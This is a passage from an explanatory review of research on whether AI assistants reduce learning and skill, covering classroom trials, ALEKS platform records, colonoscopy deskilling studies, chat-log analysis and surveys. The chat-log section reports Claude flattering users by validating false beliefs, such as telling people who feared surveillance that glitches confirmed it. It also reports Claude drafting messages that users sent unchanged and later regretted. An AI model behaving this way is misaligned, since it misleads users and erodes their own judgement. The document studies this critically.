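| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
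| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 64 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores unchanged. A company that judged the two products by completed exercises would have counted both as successes, although neither taught students more than their textbook did.

Students who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better.

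The damage could have come from GPT-4's mistakes or from students copying its answers. When the researchers sent GPT Base the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. But its logic errors lowered practice scores without detectably affecting scores on the matching exam problems, so they probably didn't leave students with false ideas. Arithmetic errors, which high-school students should be able to spot, lowered practice scores about as much as logic errors did. Both patterns suggest that students were copying without reading. Few conversations with GPT Base went beyond restating the question or asking for the answer, which is consistent with copying.

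A current model would get nearly all of these problems right, but it is unclear how much that would help students. Bastani and colleagues estimate that on problems GPT Base always answered correctly, students would have lost about 3.5 points on the exam instead of 5.4. That estimate has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the loss could have disappeared or stayed the same.

The comparison between the two tools doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers, either. GPT Tutor gave hints instead of solutions, but it also had the teachers' notes and so made fewer mistakes. Any of these differences could have protected the students. Later trials of tutors designed to withhold answers separate their effects better.

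### A surprise test after 45 days

Liu's participants took their test within minutes, and the Turkish students within the same lesson. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui waited 45 days. He gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. He let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT however they liked and told the others to use books, databases and ordinary web search. After the 45 days, he invited everyone back without saying why and gave them 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the others 68.5%.

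This is the only one of these trials to show a gap that lasted for weeks, so its weaknesses matter. Only 85 of the 120 students came back, in almost equal numbers from each group. Barcaui didn't check whether the control group avoided AI. If some of them used it, the true gap is probably larger than he measured. Each student prepared only one topic, but the test covered all of them, so many questions may have been about material students knew only from their classmates' talks.

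The students who used ChatGPT may have forgotten faster, which is how Barcaui interprets the result, or they may have learned less in the first place. He didn't test anyone at the start, so we can't tell which. His chart shows the ChatGPT group's knowledge falling more steeply, but it assumes that both groups began at 100% and draws a smooth curve down to their final scores.

Study time points to the second explanation. The ChatGPT group reported an average of 3.2 hours of work, and the control group 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for this difference, the gap fell from 11 points to 6.5. He concludes that ChatGPT does harm that reduced study time doesn't explain. The adjustment is weak support for that conclusion because it compares the groups at about 4.5 hours, more than most of the ChatGPT users spent and less than most of the control group did. The hours are also self-reported, and the test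 statistic the paper gives for the difference is less than half of what its own averages imply.

The students with ChatGPT saved 2.6 hours, and six weeks later they knew somewhat less. Whether this left them worse off depends on what they did with the time and whether they needed to know the material.

### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Professional programmers often need to learn a tool while using it to finish a job. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two short coding tasks using Trio. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

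The AI group scored about 50% on average and the others about 67%, according to *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and skill. The AI group was only slightly faster, and the difference could have been due to chance, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did. Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

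The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, so they had practised just that. Shen and Tamkin recorded everyone's screen, and they sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
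| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it fix or check the code repeatedly | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 86% |

Weighted by size, the three lower groups average about 33% and the three higher groups about 69%, which is roughly the same as the people who had no AI. This is encouraging for people who ask an assistant for explanations. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own methods, as in Liu's second experiment. A programmer who asks an assistant to explain its code may be someone who would have learned the library well anyway.

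Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, described the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. At every level of experience, people without AI scored higher on average. So never-skilling is a risk for experienced programmers learning a new tool, not only for students. The finding runs against Anthropic's commercial interest, since it sells a coding assistant.

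In pilots on another recruitment site, Shen and Tamkin caught about a third of participants using AI when it wasn't allowed. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. They solved the problem by changing sites and watching the screen recordings. Most studies of unaided performance, including Barcaui's, had no such check.

### A trial that found no harm

Not every trial finds a loss. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants worked with or without an AI assistant to propose the root cause of a problem, then answered questions about the task without help. Some of the gains from AI carried over, and the study found no evidence of harm to either more or less educated participants. Less educated participants did modestly better if they had used the AI.

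Unlike Liu's participants, who had to solve new problems, people in this study answered questions about the task they had just done, so someone who remembered the assistant's explanation could do well. The paper therefore calls its result "carry over" rather than learning.

An assistant can replace practice or explain something that a textbook explains badly, and most people probably use it for both. The trials with the clearest losses made it very easy to replace practice. Liu's assistant already had the solutions, and Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could. These conditions resemble a busy day at work more than voluntary study, so the average effect of AI on learning may vary a lot between settings.

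### Missed practice and lost skill

In these trials, people who had used AI did worse without it mostly because they had gained less skill, which is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. The programmers had never used Trio, and the students were still learning the mathematics, so they had little skill to lose. The control groups improved with practice, and the AI groups got less practice.

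The same applies to the fraction experiments, even though adults learned fractions at school. Ten minutes with a chatbot doesn't make people forget how to multiply fractions, but the control group had just practiced on a dozen problems. In both experiments, one of the three final problems exactly repeated a practice problem, which the control group had had a chance to work out by hand a few minutes earlier.

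Liu and colleagues offer two other explanations, both about motivation. People who have just received several answers in seconds may start to feel that a two-minute problem takes too long. They may also give up sooner because they missed the chance to find out that they can solve hard problems. Either explanation, if true, would be more worrying than a missed warm-up, because the effect might spread to tasks where the AI had never helped. The experiments didn't measure either one.

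A third group that spent the practice period watching an unrelated video would help to separate these explanations. If the AI users did no worse than that group, they had only missed out on practice. If they did worse, the AI had lowered their skill or their willingness to try. None of these four studies included such a group.

Detecting deskilling takes a longer study. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that airline pilots' seldom-practised flying skills had degraded in automated cockpits. Thinking skills, such as navigating and recalling procedures, suffered most. The pilot study is a better guide than a short online session to what might happen to accountants after years of AI use, but it can't show how large the effect would be for them.

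Randomised trials are harder to run over years, but testing people before and after they get a tool isn't enough. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that such comparisons can document a decline but can't show whether it comes from lost skill, reduced effort or a change in the cases people see. It proposes giving teams the tool in random order, so that those still waiting serve as a comparison for those that have it. Some teams, also chosen at random, would get extra training. If the training prevented the decline, missing practice was the cause.

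Low stakes could bias the existing trials either way. No money depended on the answers Liu's participants gave, and people who needed the answer might have tried harder. But the Turkish students had grades at stake and still copied. Incentives may not protect people much if they don't realise they are learning less.

### If the AI is always there

The main objection to all these trials is that they measure the wrong thing. Nobody judges accountants on long division without a calculator. If people will always have an AI, how well they do with it is what matters, not their unaided score. By that standard, the Turkish students with GPT Tutor did very well, scoring more than twice as high on practice problems as those with a textbook.

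A well-known argument in philosophy strengthens the objection. In their 1998 essay *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so the address in it is one of his beliefs. On this view, a test that took away the notebook would damage Otto's memory and then measure the damage. If an assistant is part of someone's mind in the same way, researchers who remove it are doing something similar.

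Clark and Chalmers set conditions for counting a tool as part of the mind. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there without a second thought. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they were less sure that this was essential. A chat assistant on a phone meets the conditions about access. Many of Shaw and Nave's participants also trusted the assistant's answers without a second thought, but as a result they gave wrong answers to puzzles they might have solved alone. The assistant's answer is also usually new to the user, who has had no chance to accept it beforehand.

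Otto is also the only person who writes in his notebook, whereas the company behind an assistant can change what the assistant tells people, as OpenAI did by accident in April 2025. The company may also have its own reasons for wanting people to use the assistant often. Someone who treats the assistant as part of their own mind lets the company's objectives influence their thinking.

The objection is still reasonable for many tasks. An adult who needs to add two fractions once a year loses nothing important by asking a machine.

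The comparison with a calculator is weaker when the user has to catch the tool's mistakes. Bastani and colleagues argue that ChatGPT differs from a calculator because it handles a much wider range of intellectual tasks and is often wrong. The objection about errors was much stronger in 2023, when GPT-4 got half of the school's problems wrong. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but each one is harder to notice and people get less practice looking for them. Someone also has to judge whether the AI has answered the right question. An assistant can correctly calculate the lower payment on a 30-year loan and still leave a homeowner worse off if nobody asks about the total cost.

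Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz with this objection in mind. They left out questions on writing code, since an assistant can do that, and tested whether people could read code, find errors in it and understand the concepts behind it. A programmer needs those abilities to supervise an AI, and the group that had used AI did worse on them. Of the four studies, only theirs had a test designed around what people still have to do when they have an AI.

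Another reason for learners to practise unaided is that some skills build on others. Liu and colleagues give the example of fractions, which a machine can handle but which students need in order to understand algebra. Hamsa Bastani, in an interview reported by Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, worries that students who use AI as a crutch won't build the basic skills they need to use it well later. If she is right, people would eventually perform worse even with the tool, which undermines the calculator objection. None of these trials followed people long enough to test this.

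Finally, people can't always use the tool. Connections drop, companies withdraw models or raise prices, and people have to think without help in meetings and exams. For most people this is an occasional nuisance, but in some jobs a person is there specifically to handle rare failures. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration has advised pilots to use autopilot less, so that they can still fly when it fails.

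Researchers could answer much of the objection by giving both groups an assistant after a period of practice with or without AI. The assistant would be right most of the time, as real ones are, but would make a few planted mistakes. If the people who had practised alone caught more of them, that would show the skill is still useful when AI is available. If both groups caught the same number, a lower unaided score in the AI group would be much less worrying.

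## Records from classrooms, clinics and chat logs

The trials that take the tool away rarely follow anyone for more than a few weeks. Schools, hospitals and AI companies keep records that cover far more people, sometimes over years, and those people have grades, health or relationships at stake. But nobody randomly assigned them to use AI, so researchers have to find a fair comparison within the records.

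### Mathematics problems after ChatGPT

More than four million students a year use ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that picks problems to match what each student seems to know. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Sina Rismanchian of the University of California, Irvine, and colleagues at McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, analysed 3.2 million records of students working on problems between 2015 and 2025. The students ranged from fifth grade to college algebra.

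The records don't show who used AI, so the researchers compared two kinds of problem. A word problem, such as one about mixing two paints, is all text, so a student can paste it into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds. A graphing problem requires the student to read a plot and move points or lines inside the ALEKS window, so there is nothing to paste. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, time spent on word problems fell steadily, while time spent on graphing problems stayed level.

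| Students | Change in relative time on word problems after eleven quarters |
|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1% (could be chance) |
| Middle school | −9% |
| High school | −31% |
| College | −27% |

These figures are estimates for the end of the period, when the gap was widest. A model that assumes a single drop at ChatGPT's release, and so averages over the whole period, gives only 10% for college students.

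Comparing word problems with graphing problems is useful because many other things changed in those years. Students whose schooling the pandemic had disrupted reached college, and teachers revised their courses. If students had started spending a tenth less time on every problem, a four-minute word problem and a three-minute graphing problem would both have become shorter, but the ratio between them would have stayed the same. Whatever changed the ratio had to affect word problems in particular, begin around the end of 2022 and keep growing. The differences by age also point to chatbots, since ten-year-olds do less of their work unsupervised online than college students do.

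Before ChatGPT, the time college students took on word problems was already rising relative to graphing problems, by about 0.7% a quarter. If that trend would otherwise have continued, the true fall in relative time after ChatGPT was larger, about 36%. But the earlier rise looks partly cyclical, so the smaller estimate is safer.

### With and without a supervisor

Students might also have worked faster because they had become more efficient. To test this, the researchers used the same company's placement test, which more than 400 US colleges use to decide what mathematics course a new student may take. Some students take it under supervision at a testing centre and others at home. Among unsupervised students, time on word problems fell by about 12% relative to graphing problems. Among supervised students it didn't change, with a margin of error of about 3% either way. If students had become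 more efficient at word problems, both groups would have been faster.

The same test shows whether students answered correctly. The software chooses most questions based on a student's previous answers, which would distort a comparison over time. The researchers therefore used only the one question in thirty that it assigns independently of those answers. Over the eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graphing problems, fell by 25% on supervised tests and rose by 85% on unsupervised tests. AccuTrain's *AI Is Eroding Math Skills with Faster Solutions and Lower Test Scores* places this rise in practice sessions, but the researchers measured it on placement tests.

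Press accounts have also overstated the fall. Entrepreneur's *Is ChatGPT Dulling Your Brain?* reports that students became "25% less likely" to answer word problems correctly, but the 25% is a fall in the odds, which are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. AccuTrain puts the earlier success rate on supervised word problems at about 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by a quarter gives 3 to 1, or 75%, a drop of about 5 percentage points. The drop would be about 7 points if students had started at 50%. AccuTrain itself reports a fall from 80% to 60%, which would cut the odds by more than 60%.

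The evidence about learning is much thinner than the evidence about time. It comes from 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions, and the margin of error puts the fall in odds between 2% and 44%. Starting from 80%, that means anything from almost no change to a fall of 11 points. As a check, the researchers randomly shuffled the labels on the questions. An effect at least as large as the real one appeared in 5.6% of shuffles across all questions and in 2.7% of shuffles restricted to questions of similar difficulty.

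They argue that only AI use can explain why students did worse under supervision and better without it. That is persuasive for the unsupervised results, since it is hard to see what else would make students both faster and more accurate only when nobody is watching. The drop in supervised scores could have a separate cause. If students had become worse at reading long questions, for example, they would do worse on supervised word problems whether or not they had practised with a chatbot. Supervised scores showed no such decline before ChatGPT, but those data begin in mid-2020, so the earlier period is short and includes the pandemic.

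The time records and the test scores also come from different groups of students, so the researchers cannot show that a student who rushed through practice later failed. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, and the fifth has interned there. One advantage of their data over a typical before-and-after study is that ALEKS added no generative AI of its own, so whatever changed must have come from outside the platform.

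ALEKS uses correct answers and response times as proxies for what a student knows. If the answers come from a chatbot, the platform may credit the student with mastery and move on to topics that depend on it. The student's record would show rapid progress, just as practice scores did for the Turkish students who copied from GPT Base.

Smaller studies can look at AI use more directly. In an earlier paper that the ALEKS researchers summarise, Rismanchian and colleagues followed 70 undergraduates on a course and looked for signs that a chatbot had done most of the work. In a philosophy course, 20% relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment, and between 41% and 70% did so at least once. More than half of those with clear signs of AI use denied it. These signs can misidentify some students, but the denials suggest that asking students whether they used AI would not fully solve the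 problem with the ALEKS records.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

Doctors with decades of practice are a better test of deskilling than students because they have an established ability to lose. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

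At the end of 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. As part of a larger trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations in the three months before the software was introduced with those on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the software. They measured the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and was still lower after they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

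The fall is 6 percentage points, or about 21% of the original rate. Summaries often give one figure without saying which it is. In a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) write that performance "fell by 6·0%", which taken literally would be a smaller drop, to about 26.7%. Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025) gives a 20% decrease, which is roughly right as a relative figure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives both. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* has slightly different numbers, ending at 22.1%, apparently from an early version of the results.

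The random choice of AI days doesn't help with this comparison, because everyone in the "before" group was examined earlier. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. A busier schedule could make doctors less thorough, and the new patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. The clinics had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as it would if their high rates that autumn had been due to chance.

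Some other results suggest that deskilling was not the only cause of the decline. On AI days in the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than on days without AI but less than before anyone had the software. Budzyń and colleagues infer that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it. But the numbers also fit a change in patients or workload, which would lower detection on both kinds of day. The fall on AI days, taken by itself, was small enough to be chance.

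The missed growths were probably mostly less dangerous ones. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Doctors found eight cancers in the second period and six in the first, but these numbers are too small to be reassuring.

Van de Sande and colleagues accept the result but suggest another interpretation, which they call *skill reallocation*. If software reliably spots polyps, doctors may pay less attention to spotting them and more to exposing the whole bowel wall and judging what they find. This shift becomes unsafe if hospitals don't preserve doctors' ability to work without the software, so Van de Sande's group recommends regular practice with it switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for controlled trials.

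### A Norwegian study finds no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and so served as their own control. The study measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a slightly different measure from the Polish one. Mori was also an author of the Polish study.

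| Detection rate | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Experienced doctors did about as well after the AI period as before it. The results don't rule out a modest loss, but one as large as in Poland is unlikely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If timing is the explanation, the decline in Poland may have been a lapse in attention that passes once the software is gone. Doctors would then need reminders to look rather than the retraining that a lost skill would require.

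The Norwegian doctors may also have relied on AI too little to become dependent on it. It didn't help the experienced ones find more polyps, and some found its sound signal disturbing.

The result for less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. Their rate was higher after using AI than before, but most of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. These doctors were also about 17 months further into the study, on average, after using AI, and trainees would normally improve over that time. Without a comparison group that never had AI, a finding of no change could mean that AI did no harm or that it prevented some of the expected learning. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so their individual rates are unreliable. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*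 (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better work later, but it included only six people.

The colonoscopy studies show that deskilling is hard to establish even when researchers know exactly when the AI was on and can measure performance objectively. The software in these studies was also built for one narrow task, so the results provide little evidence about a general assistant that a doctor might ask for a whole diagnosis.

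### Conversations with Claude

Unlike the ALEKS records, chat logs contain the user's request and the AI's answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

The researchers wanted to know how often an assistant might leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or taking actions that conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so they mostly rated the *potential* for each kind of distortion. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small Claude model removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one rated the potential for distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

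| Kind of distortion | Rated "none" | Rated "severe" |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings | Claude confirms delusions or makes up information |
| Value judgements | Claude helps users clarify their own values | Users systematically hand over moral judgement |
| Actions | Claude helps with low-stakes or technical tasks, and users stay in charge | Users hand over many decisions across different areas of life |

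Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues point out that, at the rate for distorted beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Claude validated what users already believed more often than it invented facts, which was rare. It told people who thought they were under surveillance, for example, that everyday glitches confirmed their belief. Users mostly sought this validation and built on it, much as in the simulated spirals with a flattering assistant. In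 conversations with potential for distorted action, Claude often wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, and users seemed to send them unchanged.

The researchers also found signs of actual harm. Users had adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and had taken an action they regretted in 0.018%. Some users who had sent messages that Claude wrote said "it wasn't me". Both rates are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chat to report that its advice went wrong, and the researchers could not link one person's conversations.

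The low rates depend on a classifier whose accuracy is uncertain for cases this rare. More than 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Errors matter most when counting something rare. If the classifier wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for two-thirds of the 0.076%. It would also have missed some real cases, and the initial screening discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The figures are good enough to show that severe cases are uncommon, but not to compare months or companies closely.

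The rates also don't show how often people stop thinking for themselves. Sharma and colleagues explicitly exclude deskilling that leaves people able to see the world accurately and act on their values. Someone who has Claude do all their coding would normally score "none", because the task is technical. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, and Shen and Tamkin found that people who used AI in that field learned less. The homeowner who asks for a verdict on the loan and accepts it would probably not count as a severe case either.

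To look for a trend, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, which Anthropic keeps for longer than unrated ones. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The share also rose within the highest-risk subjects, so a change in what people talked about doesn't fully explain the increase. But the increase was gradual, and the new models may not have caused it. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or people may have submitted fewer complaints as models made fewer basic mistakes, so that emotional conversations made up a larger share of the rated ones.

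### What users approved of

Rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true for all three kinds of distortion and across subjects. Laboratory participants also preferred an AI that agreed with them about their conflicts.

The pattern changed when there were signs of actual harm. People who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave more positive ratings than average, but those who had acted against their values, or made judgements that weren't their own, gave far fewer. Sharma and colleagues explain that the classifier often recognises these last two harms by the person's regret, while people who have come to believe something false usually don't know it. The comparison is partly circular, since people who express regret are bound to be less satisfied.

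Even so, it bears on OpenAI's plan, after the GPT-4o update, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking people a month later might well reveal that a break-up message was bad. It would be much less useful for catching a conspiracy theory, because someone who still believed it would presumably still be grateful.

The ratings don't prove that users preferred the harmful part of a conversation. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so users may have been thanking Claude for its patience or for a well-written letter. Most people never rate anything, and nobody knows how those who did would have rated a more careful answer.

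Companies also usually train on scores from a *preference model*, which predicts people's choices between replies, rather than on raw thumbs-up ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite bad answers, such as a user asking Claude to make a moral decision for them, and generated 32 replies to each. They then picked the reply with the highest preference model score from larger and larger sets of these replies. If the model gave higher scores to replies that took over the user's judgement, such replies would have been picked more often as the sets grew.

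Replies that made the judgement for the user stayed about as common as before. The raw ratings suggested a worse result, so the other standards in the preference model's training may have offset some of the effect of approval. But the preference model didn't steer Claude away from these replies either, although the sets often contained better ones. A second scoring rule, which always chose a reply that left the judgement with the user when there was one, shows what the preference model could have selected. The prompts were artificial, so the test can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

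## Surveys of users

Chat logs show what people ask an assistant for, but rarely why they ask or how they think it affects them. Researchers can ask about both in surveys. In surveys by the research organisation RAND, the share of US middle school students concerned about AI harming their critical thinking rose from 48% in February 2025 to 68% in December (Prothero, 2026, *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills*). The share using AI for homework also rose, from 30% in May to 46% in December. Heather Schwartz, who co-directs RAND's youth panel, pointed out that thinking AI harms your critical thinking isn't proof that it does.

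The surveys cited as evidence of harm ask users about their habits rather than their worries. Researchers give each questionnaire once and look for correlations between the answers.

### Knowledge workers and their examples

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The researchers, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, recruited participants from many occupations and countries through Prolific. About 72% were under 35. Each participant described three real tasks in detail, and 936 examples remained after the researchers removed vague and duplicate answers. For example, a nurse had used ChatGPT to write a pamphlet for diabetic patients, and a teacher had made a picture about hand washing.

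Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. They mostly meant that they had made sure the result was good enough, for instance by checking it against a hospital guideline. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

For each extra point of confidence in the AI, the odds that someone reported thinking critically were about half as high, so a person with a 60% chance at one level would have a 43% chance one point higher. The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in doing the task alone, and 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the AI's output.

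Either complacency or good sense could explain this pattern. People are probably most confident in AI on easy tasks, which need the least thought. One participant who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional said that critical thinking "didn't feel relevant". The researchers didn't record whether the AI's output was right, so they can't tell how often people skipped a necessary check.

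Fortune (2025) reported that leaning too much on tools such as ChatGPT "is associated with weaker critical thinking". Participants had reported only whether they thought critically about a particular task, not how well they could do it, so the survey did not measure a loss of ability. The survey paper's warning that automation can leave people "atrophied and unprepared" comes from its introduction, which summarises a 1983 essay by Lisanne Bainbridge.

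### From producing work to checking it

Participants also compared the effort of six kinds of thinking with and without AI. They reported less effort with AI in most examples of each kind, from 79% for understanding and organising ideas to 55% for evaluating them. From their written explanations, Lee and colleagues concluded that effort shifts from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to fitting the AI's answer into the work, and from doing a task to supervising it. A lawyer, for example, no longer had to search for relevant laws but had to check that ChatGPT hadn't made them up.

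People reported more effort on evaluation in only 16% of the examples. Checking seems to take up a larger share of their effort because the total has shrunk, not because they check more than they used to.

Even the fall in effort is hard to interpret. It could mean people thought just as much but found it easier, left the thinking to the AI, or thought less. Lee and colleagues add that some participants confused less effort overall with less effort on critical thinking, often when they were satisfied with the AI's answer.

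### Gerlich's survey of 666 people

For *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Gerlich surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through social media, and interviewed 50 of them. People who used AI tools more had lower critical thinking scores, and a mediation analysis suggested that cognitive offloading explained much of the link.

Gerlich used a mediation analysis to split the association between AI use and critical thinking scores into a direct part and a part that runs through offloading. The total effect of AI use on the score was −0.42, which shrank to −0.17 when Gerlich added offloading to the calculation. The difference of −0.25, about 60% of the total, is the indirect effect, in which people who use AI more also offload more, and people who offload more score lower. The analysis assumes that AI use comes first and poor thinking last, and it can't test that order.

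A bigger problem is that the critical thinking scores come from people's descriptions of themselves. The published questionnaire has 23 questions, including age and gender, and eight of them cover critical thinking. One asks how often people evaluate their sources, and another how confident they are that they can spot fake news. Gerlich writes that the questionnaire drew on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a test with 25 multiple-choice questions and 25 open-ended ones, and the technology news site The Decoder accordingly reported that the scores came from standardised tests. Gerlich does list self-reported measures among the study's limitations.

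The offloading questions are also broad, covering how often people use search engines, whether technology has made it faster to find information, and how dependent people are on digital devices. Someone who uses AI a lot would naturally score high on these, so the analysis can't cleanly separate offloading from AI use.

Two tables in Gerlich's study give different correlations between AI use and critical thinking, −0.49 and −0.68. Both are negative, but in the regression, people who relied more on AI for decisions had higher critical thinking scores once the other factors were taken into account. A table meant to relate critical thinking to AI use has no row for AI use. Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a second table because it duplicated that one, and states that the conclusions are unaffected. However, the new table's figures for education still match those in the table with no row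 for AI use, although the two are meant to analyse different outcomes.

### How a correlation can arise without any effect

Suppose a survey covers 100 younger and 100 older adults. The younger adults use AI more, and the older adults are more likely to check their sources, perhaps because they have had more practice. Suppose also that using AI has no effect on anyone's checking.

| | Daily AI users | Of whom check sources | Other people | Of whom check sources |
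|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Older | 20 | 14 (70%) | 80 | 56 (70%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 46 (46%) | 100 | 64 (64%) |

Daily users are 18 points less likely overall to check their sources, but there is no difference within each age group, so the gap comes from age. Differences in education can create a misleading gap in the same way. In Gerlich's sample, more educated people used AI less and rated their critical thinking higher, while the youngest participants used AI most and rated theirs lowest. The regression accounts for education, but its published list of predictors doesn't include age. Nearly half of the participants had doctorates, so the sample is also a poor guide to the British public.

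The influence could also run the other way. Someone who has never enjoyed working through a problem has more reason to hand it to an assistant. *Differentiation under pressure*, a study of graduate students, proposes this order, with critical thinking as a predictor of how people come to depend on AI. A single survey would show the same correlation in either case. To separate the two, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly, starting before they used AI much, or assign AI use at random.

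### Students who use AI routinely

For *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues surveyed 299 science, technology, engineering and mathematics students at five North American universities in spring 2025 about their habits across a whole course of study. Students rated their trust in AI, how routinely they used it for coursework, and three habits: reflecting on their own understanding, wanting to know why something works, and questioning evidence.

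Students who trusted AI more used it more, and those who used it more reported weaker thinking habits. A student whose use was one standard deviation above average would typically score 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need to understand. The gap in reflection is large for a survey of this kind. The paper has some statistical errors, such as an estimate outside its own confidence interval, but the overall pattern is clear.

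Choudhuri and colleagues compared students in the earlier and later years of their degrees, and students with less and more experience of AI. The links between trust, use and habits did not differ significantly in either comparison. This gives no sign that students grow out of careless use with experience, but with only about 150 students in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference.

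Students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more, and so tended to report weaker habits. The confident participants who thought more critically in Lee and colleagues' study were confident that they could do the task without AI, which makes it easier to notice a bad answer. Being good with computers doesn't help much with noticing one.

Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which delegation weakens habits and weaker habits lead to more delegation. They acknowledge that they found associations rather than causes, and a one-off survey can't show a cycle.

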